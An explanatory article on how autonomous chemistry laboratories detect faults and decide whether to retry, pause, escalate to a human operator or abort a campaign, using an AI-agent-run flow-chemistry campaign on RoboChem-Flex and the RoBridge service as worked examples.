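# When an autonomous laboratory should stop itself: retries, escalation to human operators and campaign abort rules

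## How a closed-loop experiment runs and where it can stop

A self-driving, or autonomous, laboratory is a set of automated instruments whose software chooses each experiment from the results of earlier ones. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a laboratory into three parts: hardware that handles and measures samples, artificial intelligence that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the work and keeps the data. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, formulations or reaction conditions when there are more combinations than anyone could test. A single experiment is called a run, and a series of runs towards one objective is called a campaign.

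Campaigns can last for days and run overnight, when the operator (the person responsible for the apparatus) is at home. Sooner or later a pump jams, a vial runs dry or a spectrometer returns meaningless readings. The system then has to try again, call someone or stop, and somebody has to decide in advance which.

### RoboChem-Flex, RoBridge and Óptima

In *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026) describe RoboChem-Flex, a platform for flow chemistry, in which reactions take place in liquid moving through narrow tubing instead of in a flask. They built it from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts, and estimate that it costs about US$5,000 if a laboratory analyses the samples on an instrument it already has. Two sampling robots draw reagents from sealed vials and mix them. Two syringe pumps then move the mixture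 as a slug, a short plug of liquid with carrier solvent on either side, into a reactor that heats or illuminates it. In the fully automatic version, the slug goes on to an instrument such as a benchtop NMR spectrometer, which identifies compounds by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The OmniPlatypus software controls the devices.

The platform has its own optimiser, the algorithm that proposes the next run, but in July 2026 an AI agent took over the planning. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, Óptima, as a system of large language models that sets up and supervises campaigns. The models write a program that runs the loop and gets each new set of conditions from a separate optimisation service. The agent steps in again when something needs interpreting.

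RoBridge is a small web service that runs on the robot's computer and connects the agent to the robot. A remote program can use it to look up what the robot can do, submit experiments and collect results. RoBridge rejects any request that does not fit the robot's current state.

### One run from proposal to result

The reaction in the July campaign used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom with three fluorines) to a larger molecule. Seven conditions could vary, including the catalyst, the amounts of the reagents, the light intensity and the residence time (how long the slug spends in the reactor). Because the optimiser had no data yet, Óptima chose the first six sets of conditions itself and spread them widely over the possibilities. The first set specified 50% light intensity and a residence time of 30 minutes.

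The program translated these conditions into a request and sent it to RoBridge, which checks names, units and limits against the machine's live configuration. For instance, the operator had asked for any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the mounted lamp has only five settings, so RoBridge publishes those five as the permitted values. This check is meant to reject a faulty experiment before it uses reagents and instrument time.

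Run R0044 started at 16:11 UTC on 24 July. The robot prepared a 650-microlitre slug and sent it through the reactor. The NMR data folder is time-stamped 49 minutes after the start. The run ended after 57 minutes with a yield of zero and a note that the analysis had passed. The program gave the zero to the optimiser as a valid result, and the next run began.

Initial checks do not catch every error. An earlier attempt at the same experiment, R0042, had got past RoBridge and then failed at the spectrometer because the requested acquisition time was invalid for the default measurement protocol. Analysis comes last, so the slug had presumably already been used up. A second run with the same invalid setting was queued, and Óptima stopped the campaign before that run could start.

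The optimiser in this loop, as in most self-driving laboratories, uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. For any untested conditions *x*, the surrogate gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the conditions with the best score are run next. A common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*). Raising β shifts the choice from conditions with good predicted results towards conditions with high uncertainty. Pilon and colleagues used a version of this rule on the same reaction. After 15 initial runs and 13 chosen by the optimiser, they had a yield of 71% with a residence time of two minutes. The software then raised β, as it was set to do after three similar yields in a row, and 21 further runs elsewhere in the space found no better result.

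Every result goes into the surrogate model, so a false result can misdirect many later runs and do more harm than a missing one, which wastes only one run.

### Four levels at which a stop can act

"Stop" is ambiguous in an autonomous laboratory because the work has several levels. OmniPlatypus builds each experiment out of small actions, such as filling a syringe or moving a reagent out of a vial. These actions make up a run, runs make up a campaign, and campaigns share one physical platform. The examples in the table come from Möller and colleagues' description of the robot.

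| Level | What stops | What can carry on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One device action | The run, if a second attempt works | OmniPlatypus recovers by itself from device errors that it recognises |
| Run | One experiment | The campaign | A run fails a quality check on its NMR peak, and the optimiser never receives its yield |
| Campaign | All remaining runs | The platform, for another campaign | Óptima stops the series after the bad NMR setting |
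| Platform | All new work, for every user | Nothing new, until a person releases the hold | An operator puts the robot under maintenance before working on it |

A stop at one level can leave another level untouched. When an NMR peak failed its quality check in run R0060, the program paused the optimiser's side of the campaign but left the robot's side ready for the next request, which did no harm. The campaign stop in RoBridge is more awkward because it lets the run in progress finish. That works for a wrong setting in the queue but doesn't help with a leak in the current run. The maintenance hold only blocks new work. Neither is an emergency stop, so anyone who writes an abort rule has to know which kind of stop the command triggers.

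### Four responses to a silent pump

At any level, the system can respond in four ways. It can retry by repeating the step or reconnecting the device. It can pause, keeping the campaign's state so that work can resume. It can escalate by passing the decision to the operator. Or it can abort the campaign, which ends all remaining runs and means a person must decide whether to start again.

Suppose a platform like RoboChem-Flex is running overnight, at about an hour per run. At 2 a.m., the syringe pump that moves each slug stops responding to the control software while a slug is in the reactor and the lamp is on. The operator is asleep and due back at 8.

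Suppose the system retries. If the cause was a dropped connection, the pump responds within a minute and the operator finds five or six new results at 8. The interrupted run needs repeating because its slug stayed under the lamp for longer than planned. If the plunger has seized, the software is still trying to reconnect in the morning, unless somebody has limited the number of attempts. RoBridge restarts a campaign by itself after most unexpected faults, but requires a person to intervene when the same fault occurs twice in a row. The worst outcome is that the pump reconnects with a wrong record of its plunger's position. Every later run then gets the wrong volume, and the operator finds a full set of plausible but false yields. The pumps on RoboChem-Flex have encoders, sensors that track the plunger's movement, which make this error easier to catch.

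If the system pauses, the operator finds the earlier results intact and the next set of conditions queued. Reseating a cable takes a few minutes, and the campaign resumes six hours late. The slug has spent those six hours in the reactor, under full light unless the pause also switched off the lamp.

If the system escalates a fault just after 2 a.m., it calls the operator's phone. The operator may be able to fix the fault from home, or may drive in, and the campaign could be running again by 3. The operator may also sleep through the call. An escalation rule therefore needs a second rule for what the apparatus does until someone responds, and pausing is the obvious candidate.

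An abort cancels the remaining runs and puts the system in its safe state, the condition in which it can be left without creating a hazard. That probably means turning the lamp and heater off, though cooling or ventilation may have to stay on. If the pump stopped responding because of a loose cable, an abort cancels runs unnecessarily. But if acetonitrile, the flammable solvent in these experiments, leaked into the pump's electronics, an abort with a phone call is the only sensible response of the four.

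The leak would be a safety-class fault. The term is not standardised, and here it means a fault after which continuing the experiment could injure someone, release hazardous material, start a fire or wreck equipment, or a fault that removes a protection against any of these.

In all of these versions, the software has the same evidence at 2 a.m., a pump that does not respond, but the right action depends on the cause.

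It may not be clear even by the next morning whether a program was right to pause. On the evening of 26 July the operator of the Óptima campaign asked for eight new measurements by 8:30 the following day. The first gave a yield of 58.8%, the best of the campaign. The second crashed in the analysis software. The program was allowed to retry a failure only if the spectrometer had found a peak, and this one had returned no data, so it paused with one of the eight measurements done. In the morning the pause looked overcautious. The operator reclassified the crash as a random NMR failure and ordered a retry, which gave 54.5%. Three of the next four results were zero, and then a run failed before it reached the analysis. The technician who prepared the robot for its next start advised discarding everything from the crashed run onwards. Möller and colleagues do not give the cause, but the name of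 the follow-up campaign mentions refilled stock solutions, which suggests that the reagents had run low or degraded. If so, the program paused at about the right time, but by coincidence, because its retry rule did not take the state of the reagents into account.

### Why this is harder than in ordinary software

Laboratory retries use up materials and robot time, whereas a program can usually repeat a failed web request with almost no resources and no trace of the failure. Every run in the Óptima campaign took 13.6 milligrams of starting material, plus 25 millilitres of acetonitrile to carry the slug and clean the tubing, and occupied the robot for most of an hour. The vials hold a fixed amount, so a retry at night can leave a later run without reagent.

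Reactions also continue while the program waits. In a flow reactor, the time under the lamp is one of the variables under study, so a pause in the middle of a run changes the experiment, even if the pump later works perfectly. In an enzyme study on RoboChem-Flex, Pilon and colleagues put a detergent in the collection vials beforehand to disable the enzymes as each sample arrived. A slug that never reaches its vial therefore keeps reacting. Precipitated protein also partly clogged the tubing in some early runs of that study, and a slug that stands still for hours seems likely to cause more clogging.

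According to RoBridge's documentation, "A remote caller cannot see or touch the deck." No remote program can verify that a particular vial is full or that someone made up the stock solution correctly. RoBridge therefore requires a named technician at the robot to certify the layout before any chemistry starts. The certificate describes the deck only at the time of signing, so it does not show whether a vial has emptied since.

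The connection can also fail. Near the end of the July campaign, RoBridge stopped responding properly, and Óptima's status requests returned errors. The agent could not determine whether the robot had stopped, was still carrying out the run, or whether only the link between them was down. The agent kept requesting the status until the operator told it to stop. It recorded the last run as neither completed nor failed, and no result came back.

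## Detecting a fault and deciding what kind it is

In the pump example, the software's only evidence of a fault is a missing reply. A laboratory can provide other evidence, such as error messages and camera images, but each source misses some faults, so the software must use incomplete evidence to decide whether to retry or phone an operator.

### Exceptions and timeouts

The easiest evidence to collect is an exception, the error that control software raises when a command fails. An exception usually identifies the device and the type of problem, but it occurs only if the device detects the problem. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in academic laboratories, reports only Python exceptions. If a pipette tip is missing or draws in air, the robot completes its movements and the log shows a normal run.

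Devices also differ in what they treat as an error. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes two robot arms that respond differently to a position out of reach. One raises an exception and halts, while the other skips the move without a message and goes on to the next. Skipping the move can cause a collision if it was a detour around an obstacle.

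RoboChem-Flex runs each campaign in its own thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. By default, Python discards an exception that ends a thread, but RoBridge saves it so that the cause of a crash is available afterwards.

A timeout covers the case where no message arrives, but it cannot distinguish a dead device from a slow one or a broken connection. The limit is also hard to choose. RoBridge reports a run as late when it exceeds a multiple of the median duration of the campaign's completed runs, five by default. If runs take about an hour, one that stalls at 2 a.m. is reported between 6 and 7, shortly before the operator arrives. Residence times in the July campaign could range from 2 to 90 minutes, so healthy runs differed widely in length and the limit had to be loose. A limit calculated from each run's own residence time could be much tighter.

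### Checks that the process is still alive

An experiment can also end with no exception that RoBridge can detect. The thread stops, but the saved record goes on listing the campaign as running indefinitely. RoBridge therefore runs a liveness check, which tests whether the experiment is still running, whenever anyone reads the robot's status. A background process that collects results also runs the check, in case nobody reads the status.

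The check returns "alive", "dead" or "unknown". Nothing changes if the result is "alive", while "dead" starts the recovery procedure. The result is "unknown" if the check itself fails, and this never shuts down a campaign. Möller and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that destroying a live experiment because an inspection failed is "a far worse outcome than a delayed diagnosis".

That is a good rule for protecting experiments. An inspection can fail for reasons unrelated to the robot, and the next status read brings another inspection. Ending a healthy campaign by mistake wastes at least a slug and an hour of robot time, whereas discovering a dead campaign a few minutes late wastes almost nothing. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), which describes a separate system for general-purpose robots despite the similar name, is also cautious about stopping. A model repeatedly checks whether the robot's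 current action is succeeding, and the robot halts only if the model reports a failure with high confidence.

However, the comparison assumes that nothing dangerous happens during the delay. RoBridge's check concerns a program thread, which can die while the heater stays on or run normally while solvent drips onto the bench. If the unknown concerns a hazard, the delay needs a limit, which "never" doesn't set.

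The apparatus determines how long that limit can be. Suppose a reactor was at 60 °C at the last good reading, must not exceed 80 °C, and warms by at most 5 °C per minute if the heater sticks at full power. The software can allow an unknown to last (80 − 60) / 5 = 4 minutes from that reading. After that it should cut the heating, provided that the reaction is safe to cool. The heater therefore needs a separate rule, though RoBridge's rule is right for the campaign. Cutting the heating probably spoils one run, but the queue, the earlier results and the surrogate model survive, so removing the hazard does not require ending the campaign.

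### Physical sensors

A low or missing result may be a valid negative, or it may come from an execution fault or an ambiguous measurement. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that only an independent physical reference, not a success flag, can distinguish these cases.

Hamilton's pipetting robots record the pressure in every pipetting channel over time and compare the curve with the one expected for that liquid. According to Setty and colleagues, only machines that cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 have this kind of monitoring. The encoders on RoboChem-Flex's pumps are a cheaper but weaker check. They confirm that the plunger moved, but it also moves when the vial is empty.

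Gas sensors can pick up spills that a camera can't. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (*PREVENT*, 2025) fitted two to a mobile robot that carries samples in a University of Liverpool laboratory. They set the alarm threshold at 2.5 parts per million of organic vapour, the average reading from sealed vials of three solvents. In their tests the sensor was correct in 88 to 90% of cases. Readings from open or spilled isopropanol often stayed below the threshold, and partly closed vials were also hard to detect.

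Infrared cameras can detect overheating from a distance. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes pointing them at places where a fire might start, such as a hotplate, with a test threshold of 55 °C. The cameras work independently of the hotplate's own thermometer, so they can still detect overheating when that thermometer fails. However, they cover only spots chosen in advance, and a reaction meant to run at 80 °C needs a higher threshold.

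### Cameras and vision-language models

PREVENT combines gas sensors with cameras and, unlike RoBridge, stops when in doubt. While driving, the robot stops immediately if the gas reading is high or an image classifier labels what it sees a hazard. A vision-language model, which relates images to text descriptions, then classifies the object. If the model classifies it as harmless, the robot resumes by itself. Otherwise, the robot sends the operator a picture and waits. Stopping first makes sense here because it delays a moving robot by only seconds, whereas interrupting a reaction may ruin it.

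Veeramani and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. The image classifier was right in 92 to 97% of cases, depending on the task. Its errors mostly involved small transparent objects and an uncapped vial in the slot farthest from the camera. The vision-language model was right in only 40 to 63% of cases, but training it on the team's own images raised this to between 90 and 98%. The full combination made no errors in 60 runs, but the team had chosen it after 54 earlier runs and had staged the hazards in both sets. The result is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of hazard.

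Chemist Eye monitors people as well as equipment, using fixed cameras and two small vision-language models that had no extra training. Accuracy depended heavily on how the system questioned the models. When asked for a yes or no on whether a person was wearing a lab coat, the better model was right 74% of the time. This rose to 97.5% when the system asked it three questions and searched the answers for key words. When a volunteer acted out accidents by kneeling or crawling, its accuracy ranged from 50 to 97%. The models also had to choose safe positions for three robots near an accident or fire, and without a list of permitted positions they succeeded in 2 to 6 of 10 trials. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models can alert people but are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions themselves.

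Cameras do worse on the small faults that spoil data. For the OT-2, Setty and colleagues built a monitor that compares four images of each pipetting cycle with a statistical model of normal cycles and passes doubtful ones to a vision-language model. In live tests it caught a missing tip in 5 of 5 attempts and a partial dispense of coloured dye in 6 of 10. A version that sent every cycle to the vision-language model caught the partial dispense in 10 of 10. With water, which is transparent, the first version caught none of 5 and the second caught one. The robot also took about 13 seconds to halt, and the faulty dispense was over by then.

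General-purpose models may not recognise a failed action. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on simulated robot actions from chemistry laboratories. GPT-5.4 correctly distinguished failure from success 52% of the time, which is about chance level. A model the team trained on simulated failures reached 91% in environments included in its training. Newer general-purpose models have since come out, so the gap may have narrowed.

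Narrow checks are more promising. *Speak, Start, See, Sense* describes an object-detection model trained to recognise missing or misplaced vials in a rack. The training set began with fewer than 50 original photographs and was expanded to 205 by adding altered copies. The model's precision was 96%, meaning that 96% of its detections were correct.

### Disagreement between control models

A robot's controller can provide a warning before anything visible goes wrong. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 neural networks to move a robot arm by imitating human demonstrations. Each network proposes the next movement, and the arm follows the average. The proposals are similar when the situation resembles the training examples, so diverging proposals probably mean that the situation is unfamiliar. A slower rule-based controller takes over when they diverge.

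For each of the seven components of the movement, Jones and colleagues set a level that 90% of the readings in successful attempts stayed below. The detector triggers the switch only when at least three components each have eight readings above their level within a window of nine or ten. This filters out single spikes and the brief disagreement that is normal when the arm grasps an object.

The method fails when the networks all make the same mistake. In some simulated attempts, the arm left a vial slightly misplaced in its rack, but the disagreement between the networks never crossed the threshold. Inserting vials was the hardest task. With a single network in control, the arm dropped or badly tilted the vial in 62% of attempts. Averaging several networks lowered that rate, but adding the backup controller did not lower it further, and 23 to 35% of attempts still ended that way.

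### Checks before a command

All of these channels detect a fault only after something has happened, whereas a check before the command is sent can prevent it. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the limits such a check should cover, including solubility, the viscosity a pipetting system can handle and the operating range of each instrument.

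RABIT intercepts every command in an experiment script and stops the experiment if the command would break a rule, given the current state of the devices. For example, one rule is that a robot arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed. After each command, RABIT queries the devices' status and treats any difference from the expected state as a malfunction.

To test RABIT, a collaborator edited scripts 16 times in the way a careless programmer might, and Wattoo and colleagues ran them on a mock-up with educational robot arms and cardboard or toy devices. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 errors. It initially missed a collision between a vial and the platform because its rules covered the dimensions of the arm but not of the vial it was holding. After changes, it caught 12, and adding a simulator that checks the arm's path brought the total to 13. It could not detect that an arm had failed to pick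 up its vial, because the gripper had no sensor for this, and the arm continued the experiment without the vial.

A script can also obey every device limit and still be scientifically unsound. Setty and colleagues gave a language model 22 rules about particular laboratory methods, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control that must contain no DNA. The model checked 24 scripts before they ran. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.97 out of 1. Two official tutorial scripts that the team had counted as correct turned out to contain a tip-reuse error. But these checks only catch faults that a rule covers, and RoBridge had no rule against the setting that spoiled run R0042.

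### How the four main systems performed

The results below come from staged faults, simulation or replayed recordings. None of the four teams measured how its system performs over months of ordinary laboratory work.

| System | Task and trials | Detection | False alarms | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT, Veeramani and colleagues | Driving to a station, picking up a rack, placing a rack; 60 runs, half with a hazard | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Real robot, staged hazards |
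| Chemist Eye, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues | Lab coats (2,000 images) and acted accidents | 97.5% and 97% accuracy with the best questions | Included in accuracy | Real recordings replayed in simulation |
| SAFE-CHEM, Jones and colleagues | Lifting, placing and inserting vials; 300 attempts per task in the success tests | F1 of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.87 | Included in F1 | Simulation; a demonstration on a real arm without success rates |
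| RABIT, Wattoo and colleagues | 16 unsafe edits to scripts | 8, then 12, then 13 | None | Planted errors, mostly on a mock-up |

### Classifying by cause or by consequence

After detecting a fault, the software has to classify it, and one way is by cause. UniteLabs' *Error Handling*, part of the documentation for a laboratory workflow platform, distinguishes technical, operational and scientific errors. Technical errors include device timeouts and lost connections, and the platform retries the step automatically. An operational error might be a device that is unavailable when needed, and a scientific error might be a sample outside its expected range. The program can respond to operational and scientific errors by pausing for an operator.

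Sorting faults by cause is useful because it suggests who can fix them. Software can reopen a connection, but a chemist has to judge a strange sample. Sorting by cause doesn't indicate how much harm a fault could do in the meantime.

UniteLabs' scheme classes a device timeout as a technical error, so the system retries after a message such as "temperature sensor timed out". Möller and colleagues likewise give a sensor timeout as an example of a transient fault, one likely to clear when RoBridge restarts the platform. Both responses are right for a storage rack of stable solids at room temperature, because the temperature is only logged for the record and the worst outcome is a gap in the log.

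On a heated reactor, the controller may use the temperature sensor's readings to set the heater power. If the readings stop, a badly designed controller may hold the heater at its last setting, or treat the missing value as zero and heat at full power. If the over-temperature cut-off uses the same sensor, it stops working too. The fault has then removed a protection against fire, so it is safety-class even if the readings return ten seconds later.

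The class of a fault also depends on what the device is monitoring and what state the apparatus is in. If the rack holds peroxides that decompose when warm, a lost reading there is also a safety matter. If the reactor is cold and its heater is disconnected, the timeout is probably harmless. A separate cut-off with its own sensor would also change the class, because one protection would still be working. The laboratory therefore has to write down in advance what each reading protects, and in which states of the apparatus.

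A laboratory can start with a published scale for grading how serious a fault is. Wang and colleagues grade failures as minor, recoverable, critical or catastrophic, separately from their type. Wattoo and colleagues' scale runs from wasted chemicals to broken expensive equipment. It has no level for injury, so a laboratory would need to add one. RABIT caught all six errors in this scale's most severe category but only one of three in the least severe.

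Grading faults from a list that people have drawn up beforehand is safer than having a model assign the grade on the spot. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.4 chose the right one of the four levels 47% of the time, and their specialised model 83%. Even the specialised model was wrong in about one case in six, which is too often for a decision about fire.

### From evidence to a class

Transient and persistent describe whether a fault will recur, and safety-class describes the harm it could cause. A fault can be both transient and safety-class, as with the reactor's sensor, so the software should check for potential harm first. The table follows that order, and the first row that fits applies.

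| Evidence | Class |
|---|---|
| A hazard sensor or camera indicates a leak, fire, spill or person in danger | Safety-class, until a person or an independent check rules the hazard out |
| A reading or device that a protection depends on has stopped working while the hazard is present | Safety-class, even if it recovers |
| The cause is unclear, and heat, pressure, moving parts or dangerous chemicals are involved | Unknown: look for an independent reading within the time limit, then treat as safety-class |
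| The cause is unclear, but even the worst plausible explanation is harmless | Unknown: keep the campaign, start no new runs, check again and call the operator if the doubt persists |
| The settings are invalid, the recipe is impossible, or the same fault has returned after a retry | Persistent |
| A connection dropped or a reply was late, and the device now responds normally | Transient |

The unresponsive syringe pump starts in the third row because acetonitrile is flammable and the lamp is on. A working leak sensor and a normal reading from an independent thermometer would move it to the fourth. If the pump then reconnects and its encoder confirms the plunger's position, it moves to the last row. Without those sensors, the software has no good way to move the pump out of the third row, so the operator gets a phone call.

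### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

Under the first row of the table, every hazard alarm counts as a serious event, so it matters how many are real. That depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a real hazard occurs in 1 run out of 1,000. A detector catches 97% of hazards and also raises an alarm in 3% of safe runs. In 10,000 runs there are 10 hazards, and the detector catches 9.7 of them on average. There are also 9,990 safe runs, which produce about 300 false alarms. Only about 3% of the alarms are real. In general, if *p* is the probability of a hazard, *s* the share of hazards caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

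*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At one run per hour, 10,000 runs take about 14 months. The operator gets five false alarms a week and a real one roughly every six weeks.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes roughly 3,000 safe runs without an alarm. PREVENT had no alarms in 30 safe runs, which is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

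Tests with many staged failures understate the share of alarms that will be false when failures are rare. At the most sensitive settings, SAFE-CHEM's detector had an F1 of 0.67, the same score it would get by flagging every attempt if half of them failed. The test data were therefore probably split about evenly between failures and successes. In a laboratory where failures are rare, a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

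A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If an alarm requires two detectors like the one in the example to agree, the expected number of false alarms drops from 300 to 9, and about half of alarms are real. However, the pair misses 6% of hazards instead of 3%. Two models that examine the same photograph are unlikely to be independent, because both can miss the same transparent piece of glass. A camera and a gas sensor are more likely to be independent.

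A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. A 3% chance of a fire justifies pausing a robot for a few seconds, so it is reasonable for PREVENT to stop and look again. Ending a three-day campaign or waking someone five nights a week is harder to justify on the same evidence. When Wattoo and colleagues visited the Berlinguette Lab, another self-driving laboratory at the University of British Columbia, staff said they had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

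## Handing control to a human operator

A phone call at 2 a.m. helps only if the operator wakes up, understands what happened, and has the means and permission to fix the fault. Most of these conditions depend on decisions the laboratory made weeks earlier.

### What to settle before a fault happens

A laboratory's staff have to decide whom the system contacts, what the message contains, which decisions that person may make, and how long the system waits for a reply. They also have to decide what happens if nobody answers, and how to keep the samples and apparatus stable in the meantime.

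The system should call whoever can get the missing evidence. In the July campaign on RoboChem-Flex, that required two people. The operator supervised Óptima remotely and could read the spectra and change the retry rules, but only the technician could see the vials. According to the timestamps Möller and colleagues published, the robot's clock was also six hours ahead of the operator's. Run R0068 probably crashed around midnight the operator's time, early on Monday morning at the robot. The retry began at about 9:40 a.m. the operator's time, mid-afternoon at the robot. If the system had alerted the technician as well, somebody might have checked the reagents several hours sooner.

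Operators should be allowed to make only the decisions they can judge from what they can see. Someone viewing a spectrum from home can judge whether to repeat a measurement, but cannot tell whether a vial is full. Restarting after a safety stop needs even stricter rules.

The waiting time depends on how quickly things get worse. A call protects the apparatus only if

time to answer + time to understand + time to act < time until harm.

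The heater in the earlier example left four minutes to act. Few people can wake up, log in and find the right control in that time, so the software should cut the heating first and then call the operator. The same applies to the lamp. The best run of the July campaign had a residence time of 14 minutes, so most operators would respond too late to save a similar slug, but calling them can still save the rest of the campaign.

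Dry powders and plastic parts can often wait overnight for an operator, but a reaction mixture may keep reacting after the lamp is off. If a sample would spoil within an hour, the laboratory has to decide in advance whether to cool it, stop the reaction chemically or throw it away.

A simple version of such a plan sorts faults by what is at stake:

| At stake | What the software does first | Whom it contacts | If nobody answers |
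|---|---|---|---|
| People or equipment | Puts the apparatus in its safe state | Phones the operator, then a second person, then the site's emergency contact | The apparatus stays in its safe state |
| Samples that spoil within hours | Cools them or stops the reaction, if possible | Phones the operator while there is still time to save them | The samples are lost and the campaign stays paused |
| Robot time only | Pauses | Sends a message to read in the morning | The campaign stays paused |

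### Two alerts for the same pump

Suppose the syringe pump from the earlier example stops replying at 2:06. Many control programs would send something like this:

> 02:06:41 ERROR device=syringe_pump_2 TimeoutException: no reply after 30 s. Campaign state: RUNNING. Acknowledge?

Everything in this alert may be correct, and a programmer at a desk could work with it, but an operator who has just woken up has to remember which pump is number 2, that it contains a flammable solvent and that there is a hot lamp next to it. "RUNNING" probably means that the program thread is alive, but it reads as if the experiment were fine. The effect of "Acknowledge" is also unclear. If it only silences the alarm, the operator may go back to sleep believing that the software is dealing with the fault, when the software has recorded that the operator is dealing with it.

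A better alert could read:

> There may be a solvent leak at the flow reactor. Please answer by 02:20. The pump that moves the samples stopped responding at 02:06, and one attempt to reconnect it failed. At 02:07 the software cut the power to the lamp, heater and pumps. The ventilation is still on. The reactor is at 34 °C and cooling. There is no leak sensor, and a small leak of acetonitrile may not show on the camera. Nobody can restart the pump from home. Reply 1 to leave everything off until 08:00, 2 if you are coming in, or 3 to ask the night guard to look through the window. If you do not answer, everything stays off and the system calls Sam at 02:20.

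This version starts with the worst plausible explanation because the operator has to rule it out. It includes the readings and says that nobody knows yet whether there is a leak. The operator can safely choose any of the three replies from bed. Restarting the pump isn't one of them, because no evidence available at home could rule out a leak.

One objection to the first line is that most silent pumps have a loose cable, and an operator who reads "possible solvent leak" ten times without finding one will stop believing it. A leak sensor would solve this better than milder wording, because the software could then send the alarming version only when the sensor is wet or broken.

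Óptima's message after run R0060, whose NMR peak failed its quality check, comes fairly close to the better version. It identified the run, gave the reason for the stop and confirmed that the optimiser had not received the result and that the robot was idle. It then offered the operator three choices: discard the run and ask for new conditions, accept the yield if an NMR expert trusted the peak, or repeat the run, which would use up another experiment. The operator chose to repeat it, and the new yield was 48.5% instead of the doubtful 25.0%.

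The message also contained several hundred words of file paths and raw data, which would be hard to read on a phone. It omitted the most important number, the analysis software's limit on peak width. The software rejects any peak wider than 0.2 parts per million (the unit of position in an NMR spectrum), and this peak was 0.33 wide. Óptima suggested that the width might be the problem, but it found the limit in the analysis log only after two more runs had failed for the same reason and the operator had asked for an investigation.

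### The nine phases of RoBridge

RoBridge, the web service between the agent and the robot, tracks who has to act next. The robot is always in one of nine phases. Every reply to a remote caller shows which party the robot is waiting for, how long it has been waiting, and which action would end the wait.

| Phase | Who must act | What is happening | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Agent | RoBridge has no vial layout | The robot stays idle |
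| Awaiting setup | Technician | A setup form is open on the robot computer | The form times out and the robot returns to its previous phase |
| Ready | Agent | A technician has certified the layout | The robot waits for a campaign |
| Starting | Robot | The software is connecting the devices | No person needs to act |
| Running | Robot, or agent if the queue is empty | A campaign is under way | With an empty queue, the robot waits for new conditions |
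| Awaiting action | Technician | The robot has paused in the middle of a run | The run does not continue |
| Stopping | Robot | The current run is finishing | No person needs to act, or can speed it up |
| Maintenance | Technician | Someone is working on the robot | New work stays blocked |
| Error | Agent | A fault needs a person at the robot | No chemistry runs |

A fault in the last phase, the error phase, needs someone at the robot, but the phase lists the agent as the party who must act, apparently because the agent has to request a new setup before a technician can complete one. A campaign program that calls a person only when the robot is waiting for a "technician" would therefore not call anyone in the phase where a person is most needed. If RoBridge is connected to a phone, the error phase should trigger a call too.

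RoBridge also never marks a robot's wait for a person as late. That makes sense during the day, when a technician may be at lunch, and it avoids nagging. At night, however, a request can stay open until morning. Each reply includes the length of the wait, so a laboratory can set its own limit and phone someone when the wait exceeds it.

### A request for help in the middle of a run

If the robot needs a vial that is missing, OmniPlatypus, the software that controls the devices, pauses the run and sends a request for help. RoBridge switches from "running" to "awaiting action" without ending the experiment's program. It then opens a form on the robot computer's screen, filled in with the current vial layout.

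The technician puts the vial in place, logs in with a name and PIN, and edits the form to match what is in the machine. RoBridge passes the corrected layout to the paused experiment, which resumes where it stopped. RoBridge also records who resolved the pause in a ledger where each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later tampering is visible.

This saves much of the work that follows a crash, when RoBridge marks every unfinished run in the campaign as failed and somebody has to resubmit those runs.

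The pause preserves the state of the program, but the chemistry may still change. An hour's wait may do no harm if the robot is still collecting reagents. If a slug is already in the reactor, its result should go to the optimiser only if the software records the true residence time. If the light was on during the pause, the result should probably be excluded even then.

The form also appears only on a screen beside the robot, so the laboratory needs another way to reach the technician when the building is empty.

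### Why the technician has to sign at the robot

A technician can resolve a pause or certify a vial layout only at the robot computer. This restriction makes sense even though people control the robot over the internet, because a technician at home would know only which vials the agent requested, and so could not confirm that those vials are actually in place.

To save the technician time, RoBridge checks the agent's request for errors that software can find before it opens the form. Examples are a vial position that doesn't exist or a mistyped CAS number (a chemical's registry number, whose last digit is a checksum). The technician then sees the compounds, the solutions to prepare and the proposed positions. RoBridge accepts the certificate only from a registered technician, and only once every vial has a position.

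The PIN shows who signed, and the location of the screen makes it likely that this person was in the room. Neither proves that the person looked at the vials. If staff can control the robot computer by remote desktop, they could open the form from home, so the screen's location would no longer be evidence that they were in the room.

The robot enters the error phase when the same fault occurs twice in a row or when RoBridge restarts during a campaign, and it can leave that phase only after a technician sets it up again. If the computer installs an update and restarts at 11 p.m., when the building is empty, the robot stands still until a technician arrives, even if no vial has moved.

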